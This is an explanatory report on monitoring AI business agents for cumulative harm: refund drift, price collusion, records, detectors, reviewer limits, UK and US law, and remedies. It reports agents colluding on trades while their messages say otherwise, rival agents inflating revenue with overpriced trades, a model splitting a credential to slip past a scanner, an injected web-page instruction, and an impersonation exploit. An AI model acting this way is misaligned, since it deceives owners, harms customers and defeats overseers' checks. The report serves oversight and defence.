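A monitor that searched only the messages would flag 33 requests, and in 31 of those the agent didn't make the trade. It would miss 53 of the 55 trades that UBS wanted. In one case the agent replied only that it was "assessing the situation", then traded in the direction UBS wanted.

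Margolin's wording of the requests affected which mismatch occurred. When the messages warned that both banks would lose money, the trader agreed but did not trade in 18 cases. When they also made the trader responsible for preventing the loss, it traded without agreeing in 20 cases.

A monitor that searched only the trades couldn't tell collusion from a trade the agent wanted to make anyway. Margolin accepts that a trade in UBS's direction does not prove intent. Some of the 53 trades probably came with no message, since the agents often stayed silent on trading days. The count also excludes agreements sent a little later. The owner should therefore line up messages and trades by time and look at what happened before and after each request.

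Asking the agent whether a request was market manipulation did little to distinguish the cases where it went along from those where it didn't. When Margolin asked, the average probability of a "yes" was about 16% in both. The agent's unprompted reasoning was more informative. The agent mentioned manipulation or similar misconduct in 52 of the 245 cases where it didn't go along, and in none of the 55 where it did.

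Margolin added the comparison of words and trades after running the simulations and tested it on one small model. A larger model might match its words to its actions more closely, or it might hide the difference better.

### Rivals that inflate each other's results

Competing agents can also help each other deceive the people who judge them. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulated a coffee supply chain with two farmers, two roasters and two retailers, each run by an AI agent. In the ordinary version, agents tried to maximize profit over 90 days, and none of the models being evaluated messaged the rival roaster.

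The researchers then gave both roasters a revenue target of $20,000 in 30 days and threatened to replace any agent that missed it. When separate copies of GPT-6 Astra ran the two roasters, each sold the other 30 kg of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, although consumers would pay at most about $30. Each firm recorded $30,000 in revenue, but neither was better off.

In a separate experiment, the target was $8,000 in profit. The trades could raise reported profit as well, because each firm counted its sale immediately but kept the overpriced coffee it had bought on its books as an asset. The researchers ran this version with and without a final *revaluation*, which marked unsold coffee down to its market value. The table gives the number of runs, out of three, with an inflated trade:

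| Model running the other roaster | Revenue target | Profit target, no revaluation | Profit target, with revaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whether the scheme went ahead depended heavily on the rival. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the same targets but refused every time. An owner who tested GPT-6 Astra only against Sonnet would see proposals but no inflated trades, and might underestimate the risk.

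This is a form of accounting manipulation, not price-fixing, and it is easier to detect than silent coordination because each firm's books include both the sale to the rival and the purchase from it. Checking a single trade would also reveal a price of $1,000 a kilogram. But two agents could do the same thing more slowly at an ordinary price. If they swapped 30 kg at $30 a kilogram 23 times, each would record $20,700 in revenue, and every trade would pass the price check. Sugiura and colleagues counted only trades at inflated prices, so a series like this wouldn't appear in their table.

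The scheme also affected other firms. In one run with the profit target, a roaster turned down orders from both retailers because filling them would have used up its overpriced coffee.

Adding one sentence to the instructions, either warning of an audit or forbidding fraud, eliminated the inflated trades. This is an easy precaution, but agents given the audit warning then pursued the target in other ways, such as selling below cost. An owner who rewards only revenue may still lose money when the agent is honest.

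### Other reasons for high prices

The strongest reason for caution about price data is that competition can produce the same prices as collusion. In the vase example, at least two innocent changes would also make $23 the competitive price:

| Why both shops charge $23 | Cost of a vase | Daily sales per shop | Daily profit per shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents coordinate | $10 | 17 | $221 |
| The supplier charges more | $14.50 | 17 | $144.50 |
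| More people want vases | $10 | 26 | $338 |

The shop's records would be enough to tell these cases apart if only one thing changed. But in a real market, costs and demand move together, and a rival may have a different supplier. The two agents might also choose similar prices simply because they run on the same model and have the same data.

Results from simple markets may not carry over to real ones either. The experiments usually have a few sellers with similar products and stable demand. *Algorithmic collusion* describes a test in which a faster-learning program exploited an ordinary Q-learning program instead of colluding with it. Keppo and colleagues, cited by Li and colleagues, found that collusion between language-model agents weakens when the agents differ as much as they typically do in real use. *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* (2024)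 concludes that any policy against such collusion needs to depend on the details of the market.

These objections are good reasons not to accuse a shop of collusion just because its prices are high, but given what happened at the German petrol stations, they are weaker reasons not to check for it.

### US law on pricing algorithms

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat an agreement between competitors to fix prices as illegal in itself, so nobody has to prove that the prices were unreasonable. They treat agreements to divide up customers the same way. As Li and colleagues note, an agreement still counts even if the members later break it, so a firm whose agent agreed on a price of $2.15 couldn't defend itself by showing that it charged $2.14.

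But charging the same price as a rival does not violate Section 1 unless there was an agreement. The two shops selling vases at $23 may therefore be acting lawfully if their agents only watched each other's prices.

Some lawmakers have tried to regulate pricing software directly. The Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act of 2024, a Senate bill quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets*, would have banned pricing algorithms that use or were trained on competitors' nonpublic data, but it did not become law. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers pricing algorithms that two or more firms use and that draw on competitors' data. It prohibits using such an algorithm as part of an illegal agreement, or coercing another firm into adopting the algorithm's recommended price.

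Neither the Sherman Act nor the California law requires a shop to estimate the competitive price or compare its own prices with it. An owner could comply with both laws and never find out that customers were paying $3 extra for a vase.

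## What the records must hold and who reviews them

A monitor can use only the facts that somebody has stored. The shop's payment records are enough to add up its refunds, but they don't show whether the agent has been ignoring customers or whether a summary left out something important. The owner would need different records for each kind of cumulative harm:

| Harm | What to store | What to compute | What raises the alarm | First response |
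|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending or refunds add up | Every amount, time, customer and supplier | Total over a rolling period | The next payment would pass the limit | Hold it and review the whole group |
| An amount grows after its check | The amount checked and each later change | Final amount, just before payment | The final amount is over the limit | Send the case to the owner |
| Small price changes compound | Every price and cost, and any planned sale | Change since a fixed date | Costs and sales don't explain the change | Restore the earlier price |
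| Too many refusals or approvals | Every claim, including unanswered ones | Cumulative sum score against the baseline | The score reaches its threshold | Have people decide claims |
| Unequal treatment | Type of claim, decision, customer's group | Gap between groups for each type of claim | A test finds a lasting gap | Have people decide the refused claims again |
| Prices coordinated with rivals | Own prices, costs and messages, and rivals' prices | Distance from the estimated competitive price | A proposal to collude, or a high price that costs don't explain | Set prices by hand and investigate |
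| Several agents leak private data | What each agent read and sent | Matches between the two | Private data in an outgoing message | Block the message |
| Judgement calls change who decides | The original items and the reason for removing each | Count of the original items | The original count required a review | Have a person review the case |
| Summaries lose important facts | The original documents | The decision that the originals support | It differs from the decision made | Reopen the decision |
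| The agent does nothing | Times of orders, sales and replies | Time since the last one | An unusually long gap | Have a person take over the task |

### Facts missing from a list of actions

*Beyond Task Success* (2026) proposes a minimum record for each action that changes something. The record includes the exact action, with the recipient and the amount, and the state just before the action, such as a snapshot of the budget and the version of the approved-supplier list. For the shop's third $90 purchase, this would show whether the agent was working from the correct total of $180 or an outdated total of $90.

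Even a complete record of the agent's messages and orders may not show whether suppliers delivered everything they charged for. In a simulation from *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), GPT-5.5 ordered 650 units from a supplier that charged for the full quantity but scheduled only part of it for delivery. No message listed both quantities together, and the agent never compared its orders with what reached the warehouse. The agent placed 17 orders with such suppliers over the year. To detect the problem, the owner would have to record what arrived as well as what the agent ordered.

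The owner also needs a copy of the agent's notes. According to a KPMG article, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, has warned that one inaccurate item in an agent's memory can affect many later decisions. If the agent wrote in March that customers usually lie about broken glass, the owner needs the date of that note to work out which refusals to review.

Keeping all this creates a privacy risk. KPMG notes that agents should have access only to the personal data they need, but a full record contains addresses, photographs and perhaps information about a customer's race or sex. The owner could reduce the risk by giving the monitor, but not the agent, access to the record.

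### A detector in four stages

Kurady and colleagues describe a detector that could produce several rows of the table from one record. Take the customer whose refund passed the $100 limit because the agent approved $80 for a lamp and a later step added $30 for return postage:

1. **Collect the events.** The detector gathers prompts, approvals, payments, retries and notes into one numbered log, and converts them to a common format with links to the originals. The log now contains both the $80 and the $30.
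2. **Rebuild the state.** It works out the facts of the case from the originals and looks up the policy. The refund is $110 and the limit is $100.
3. **Apply the rules.** It tests each step against that step's own rule and the whole case against the overall rule. The $80 and the $30 each pass, but the $110 fails.
4. **Identify the violation.** Since every step passed and the whole failed, it reports a compositional violation, names the type and sends the finding to a person or to software that can act on it.

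The first of two rules that apply throughout is to keep the full history. If a policy depends on the whole record, no part of the detector may reach a verdict from a shortened one. A monitor that read only the agent's last 50 messages might find the $30 and miss the $80. A monitor may still use one day of purchases to check a daily limit, because the limit covers only a day.

The second rule is to recount from the original evidence and ignore any total or summary that the agent's software produced. In the insurance example, where three judgement calls reduced four exceptions to one, the detector would go back to the documents and start from four.

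Kurady and colleagues use invented drift scores to show why this matters for summaries. Three successive summaries each differ from the one before by 0.06 to 0.08, within the permitted tolerance, but the last differs from the original by 0.19. All three pass a check that compares each summary only with the one before it. Longer summaries may not help much, because in research by Lee and colleagues that the paper cites, allowing more length barely changed how often compression reversed a decision.

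### Where the detector can fail

The detector can't recount evidence that has been deleted. Kurady and colleagues say that if a step deletes an exception instead of marking it as resolved, detecting the violation becomes impossible. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) recommends a source record that software can add to but never rewrite, with summaries in a separate store. Someone can then replace a poor summary with a better one made from the source. The shop would therefore keep a photograph on file even when the agent rejects it as too blurry.

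Some questions also have no objective answer to check against. For example, whether a discrepancy is serious depends on how someone reads the policy. If a similar model checks a language model's judgement, both may make the same mistake, and the detector will miss it. Kurady and colleagues therefore want the second judge to be independent of the first and to work from the text of the policy, not from past decisions.

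Misread documents can produce false alarms as well as missed violations. For example, the detector might count a $50,000 loss twice because it appears under two claim numbers. An account with $210,000 of losses would then appear to have $260,000, which exceeds the $250,000 referral limit.

Events can be missing from the log or in the wrong order, perhaps because a tool doesn't report what it did or two computers' clocks show different times. The correct verdict is then sometimes "unknown". The shop could compare its log with its bank statement each evening to find unrecorded payments, but this wouldn't reveal unrecorded refusals, because no money moves in a refusal.

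A customer's total is wrong if the customer uses several identities, and mistaking two people for one customer can also be expensive. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) describes vending agents that could see only customers' names on Slack. Somebody copied an employee's profile and persuaded an agent to agree to sell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went through, because a person still had to make the final purchase.

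The last problem is that storage and delay grow with the length of the record and the number of quantities to recount. Checking a summary is especially demanding because the detector has to make the decision again from the original documents, and Kurady and colleagues accept that this takes nearly as much work as making the decision without automation. An owner might check summaries only for large claims and a random sample of small ones.

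### Monitoring a whole sequence

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a monitor for an internal model that works alone for long periods. OpenAI had paused access to the model after it got around several restrictions. In one case, a scanner blocked an action because it contained a login credential. The model split the credential into two pieces and joined them later, so the scanner never received the complete text.

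The new monitor checks the developing sequence of actions for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

The published evidence is thin. OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had previously misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and that it judged all the missed ones low-severity. It gives no figures for catches, misses or false alarms. The model also didn't always attempt the same action again in the replays, and OpenAI tested all the new safeguards together, so the monitor's contribution is unclear.

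One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, but it did nothing because it timed out. If a shop's agent tried to pay a $5,000 refund while the payment service was down, the owner would probably still want to treat the attempt as serious.

The shop's problem also differs from the evasion that OpenAI's monitor looks for. An agent that refuses 120 claims a month instead of 40 isn't bypassing any instruction, so even a monitor that is very good at finding evasion could miss the increase.

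Andon Labs uses language models to review its vending agents in two ways. One group of models runs alongside the agents and looks for obvious misbehaviour. To save money, these models read only a short window of messages at a time, and the windows overlap so that neighbouring messages are read together. Andon Labs acknowledges that this leaves these models without enough context to tell whether an agent's statements are true, so it also periodically gives the history to a reasoning model in much larger overlapping chunks.

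Larger chunks make it easier to connect a promise with a missing payment. But a change in the refusal rate may be spread over several chunks, so ordinary software should count the refusals.

### Reviewers lose accuracy on long records

*AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested how well language models judge the individual steps of an agent's work. On the longest quarter of the records, their accuracy at judging steps fell by about 4 to 13 percentage points, and their accuracy at finding the first error fell by about 11 to 22 points. The models often missed small policy violations in long texts. Accuracy fell much less for a version of Gemini that reasoned before answering, so the problem may shrink as models improve.

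*DeFA* (2026), a method for finding the step that made an agent fail, identified the exact step in 45.8% of records with 11 to 32 steps and 17.2% of records with 33 to 130 steps. Business agents' records can be much longer, since a simulated year of running a vending machine takes thousands of messages.

Cumulative harm often has no single faulty step, so a model told to find one may pick a step anyway. If refunds are too high, the owner should ask why the total has grown.

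Specific questions seem to help model reviewers a lot. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) tested whether nine language models could tell when an assistant had given a customer somebody else's data. In the easiest version, the leaked value was obviously the wrong kind, such as a blood type in place of a delivery address. A 20-line program caught every case without a false alarm, while the models averaged 60.9% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. In a follow-up comparison, telling models to check whether the value was the right kind for the field raised the average from 58.9% to 83.8%.

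The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are now old. Newer models may need less help, but an owner loses nothing by replacing "look for problems" with "list every refusal that gives no reason".

Xu also gives a limit that applies to any reader, however capable:

accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ × TV

Accuracy here is the average of the share of bad records the reader flags and the share of good records it passes. TV, the *total variation distance*, measures how different good and bad behaviour look in what the reader sees. It ranges from 0, when they look identical, to 1, when they never look alike.

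If a good agent refuses 30% of claims and a bad one refuses 50%, the total variation distance (TV) between them for a single decision is 0.2. A reader who sees only that decision can't identify which agent made it with more than 60% accuracy. Counting the refusals in a week of 49 decisions raises accuracy to about 93%. A smarter model couldn't beat 60% on a single decision either, unless it could also determine from the evidence which claims were valid.

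### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

An owner might ask three models to review each refusal. If each misses 10% of the bad ones and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss a bad refusal only 0.1% of the time, but if they all miss the same ones, the rate will still be 10%, as with a single reviewer.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to share mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that models acting as judges were about as correlated when they came from different companies as when they came from the same one. In up to 28% of its comparisons between two systems, one system looked significantly better when every judge's vote was counted as separate evidence, but not when the test allowed for correlation between votes.

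The two papers reach different conclusions about how much the developer matters, perhaps because they used different tasks. Either way, an owner can't assume that a reviewer from another company will catch what the first one missed. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested a milder change, replacing copies of one Claude model with four different Claude models. The share of cases in which the models jointly misread a teammate fell only from 9.0% to 7.5%.

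The rule for combining votes can also affect the result. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), four models judged conversations by airline and retail service agents and split evenly on 27% of them. Counting ties as failures put the measured gap between two retail agents within 0.5 points of the reference result, while counting them as successes overstated the gap by 8.3 points. An owner who changed this rule from one month to the next could mistake the effect for a change in the agent.

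The judges' errors also depended on which agent they were judging. Claude Opus 5.5 was too lenient with the Claude agent's failures, but GPT-5 mini was harsh on another OpenAI model, so judges don't always favour their own model family. An owner who replaces the agent should therefore retest the reviewer on cases that people have already decided.

### What people can review

In August 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines, more than 500 users and total sales of just over $14,000. At that size, its staff could read almost every exchange with a customer, but they couldn't read all of the agents' reasoning, tool use and messages to one another, so the company added the model reviewers.

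An agent that handles 1,440 refunds a day makes more decisions than a small staff can review. If each review takes a person two minutes, reviewing them all takes 48 hours of work a day, or six people on eight-hour shifts, every day of the year.

Even a reviewer who reads every record might miss cumulative harm. They may read 120 refusals over a month, each with a missing photograph, and agree with every one. Kurady and colleagues cite research showing that reviewers often rely too heavily on automated recommendations, which would make agreement even more likely.

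A better method is to have an employee decide a random sample of claims without knowing what the agent decided. If the employee approves 40 of 50 and the agent approved 20 of the same 50, the owner has strong evidence that the agent is stricter than the employee, even though each refusal looked defensible.

Random samples also scale well for mistakes that a person can recognize in a single case. If 5% of decisions are wrong, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, whether the agent made 1,000 decisions or 100,000. But if one decision in 1,000 is wrong, the chance falls to about 6%. For rare, expensive mistakes, the owner needs a gate, such as the human approval that stopped the MacBook sale.

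The gate also has to stop the actions that reviewers reject. Jarmak points out that a system can record a rejection and still carry out the action. An owner can check for this by rejecting a harmless test payment and confirming that no money moves.

### The UK guidance on refunds

UK consumer law makes a business as responsible for what its AI agent does as for what an employee does, even if another company supplied the agent. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, guidance that the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published on 9 March 2026, starts from this rule.

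One of its examples is an agent that processes refund requests. The business should design and train the agent to account for customers' legal rights, such as those covering faulty goods, and the business's own terms, such as an extended returns period. Someone with appropriate experience should regularly review the agent's exchanges with customers, particularly to check that decisions reflect the nature of each request and any differences in time limits or amounts due. If the agent sometimes ignores the extended returns period, the business should quickly correct its prompts or workflow. The CMA says speed is especially important when an agent deals with many people or with vulnerable customers.

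The guidance doesn't define "regularly" or say how many exchanges to read. The invented shop, with 49 claims a week, could read them all every Friday, but that routine wouldn't work for the agent with 1,440 a day. A reviewer could also find the mistake in the example by reading a single exchange, but couldn't detect a rise in refusals that way. However, the CMA also tells businesses to check that an agent is delivering the right results, and it would be sensible to include refusal rates in that check.

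The CMA's guidance is not legally binding, but the consumer law behind it is, according to the law firm RPC's note *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*. The CMA warns that a business that breaks the law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and might have to compensate customers.

KPMG adds that data protection law requires businesses to tell people about significant automated decisions and let them contest the result or ask for human intervention. Those challenges would give the owner useful evidence, but only about the customers who pursue them.

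### How the review interval limits the loss

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) describes a hypothetical manufacturer whose purchasing agent can place orders of up to 50,000 Indian rupees (INR) by itself. A supplier's web page contains a hidden instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent follows it and makes forty purchases at 20% above the market price before the monthly review.

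At the maximum order size, goods worth INR 41,667 cost INR 50,000, so each order wastes INR 8,333. Forty orders waste about INR 333,000. If the agent places two orders on each of 20 working days, more frequent reviews would reduce the most it could waste:

| Review | Orders before the review | Maximum waste |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 40 | INR 333,333 |
| Weekly | 10 | INR 83,333 |
| Daily | 2 | INR 16,667 |

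A check with access to the market price could catch any one of these orders, so this is closer to a repeated mistake than to cumulative harm. In both cases, the maximum loss is the loss per action multiplied by the number of actions the agent takes before somebody stops it, including those it takes while the reviewer is investigating.

Reviews scheduled by date reliably limit the waste only if the agent keeps to its usual pace. An agent stuck in a loop could place all forty orders in an hour. Making it wait for a review after every ten orders would cap the waste at INR 83,333 however fast it worked.

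The reviewer also has to find the problem. If they check only that each order is below INR 50,000, the agent will pass and could waste another INR 333,333 the following month.

Darapaneni and colleagues also offer a simple model of how many actions to review. If *a* is the share of actions that nobody reviews, the expected cost per action is

*T*(*a*) = *c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*)

where *c* is the cost of one review, *h* is the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and *β* reflects how much errors spread. With a $3 review, 90 cents of expected harm and *β* = 1.5, the cheapest choice is to review about 22% of actions, at a cost of $2.18 per action. Reviewing none costs $2.25, so the exact share hardly matters. If the expected harm rises to $2.40, the cheapest choice is to review about 92%.

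The paper acknowledges that nobody has estimated these quantities for a real agent. Its model also treats every reviewed action as harmless, which is wrong for cumulative harm if the reviewer looks at one action at a time.

### What to do after an alarm

Lowering an agent's limits lets most of its work continue. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that repeatedly comes close to breaking its rules during a quarter. The system responds by reducing the amount the agent may commit alone or by requiring human review of new suppliers. This is a design scenario, so it doesn't show how well the response would work in practice.

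The right limit depends on whether the agent approves too many refunds or too few. If the shop's agent is paying too many $50 refunds, cutting its limit from $100 to $40 would send them all to the owner. If it is refusing too many claims, the lower limit wouldn't prevent any refusals. In that case, the owner should let the agent approve claims but require a person to confirm each refusal.

Pausing the agent is safer when nobody knows what went wrong. KPMG recommends having a "kill switch", but also asking whether the business needs to stop a whole process or only fix part of it. While the agent is paused, customers with valid claims have to wait unless employees take over. A pause can also leave the harm in place. If the agent has raised the price of a $20 product to $41.58, customers will keep paying that until somebody changes it.

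In another scenario from Luo and Leon-Garcia, the system detects that an agent's judgements have drifted, sends new work to a backup agent, and queues the reports from the affected period for people to review. A queue would suit the shop too, since the decisions made just before an alarm are the most suspect. But a backup that runs on the same model and reads the same notes could repeat the mistake, so it would be safer to give the new work to employees. Before the original agent returns, the owner should correct its notes and test it on old claims with known answers.

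Reversing a decision is easiest before any goods or money have moved. One of Andon Labs' agents sold everything, including a Tesla Cybertruck, for $1 during a "Happy Hour". The agent estimated that it had taken $40 for goods that would cost about $493,345. After a customer questioned the plan, the agent asked the company for guidance and cancelled the orders.

An agent's commitment is harder to undo once another firm has a deal. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a company that lowers its agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation, but the agent relies on the old approval and commits to more than the new limit. In practice, the company would have to use the marketplace's dispute process. The paper suggests that the marketplace could add a cooling-off period to give the company time to notice the mistake.

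Recovering refunds from customers is usually less promising. The shop could ask 60 people to return $50 each, but many would have made honest claims, and each dispute could easily cost more than $50 in time and lost business.

Paying customers what they should have received is fairer, but the owner may not know whom to pay. Of the 120 customers whose claims the agent refused in a month, about 80 should have received $50 each. Paying all 120 would cost $6,000, about $2,000 more than the shop owes. Employees could instead decide the claims again. At 15 minutes per claim, this would take 30 hours and cost $750 at $25 an hour. If they approved 80 claims, the total would be $4,750, which is less than paying everyone, but they can do this only if the shop has kept the original claims.

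### Harm that nobody can undo

A business can repay only the people in its records. If the shop sold vases at $23 for 30 days when the competitive price was $20, it could send $3 to everyone who bought one, at a cost of $1,530. It couldn't compensate the roughly 90 other people who would have bought a vase from it at $20, because it has no record of who they were. The rival supplier in the purchasing example also lost up to forty orders, and a refund to the manufacturer wouldn't restore those orders.

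A late payment also can't undo the delay. A customer who waited three months for $50 may have needed it in the first week, and one who gave up may never shop there again. Once payroll data has been emailed outside the company, deleting the email doesn't guarantee that nobody has read or copied the data.

These differences affect where the owner should spend money on controls. A monitor and a repayment plan may be enough for modest overcharges to known customers. Messages that could contain private data need a gate, because an alarm after they are sent is too late.
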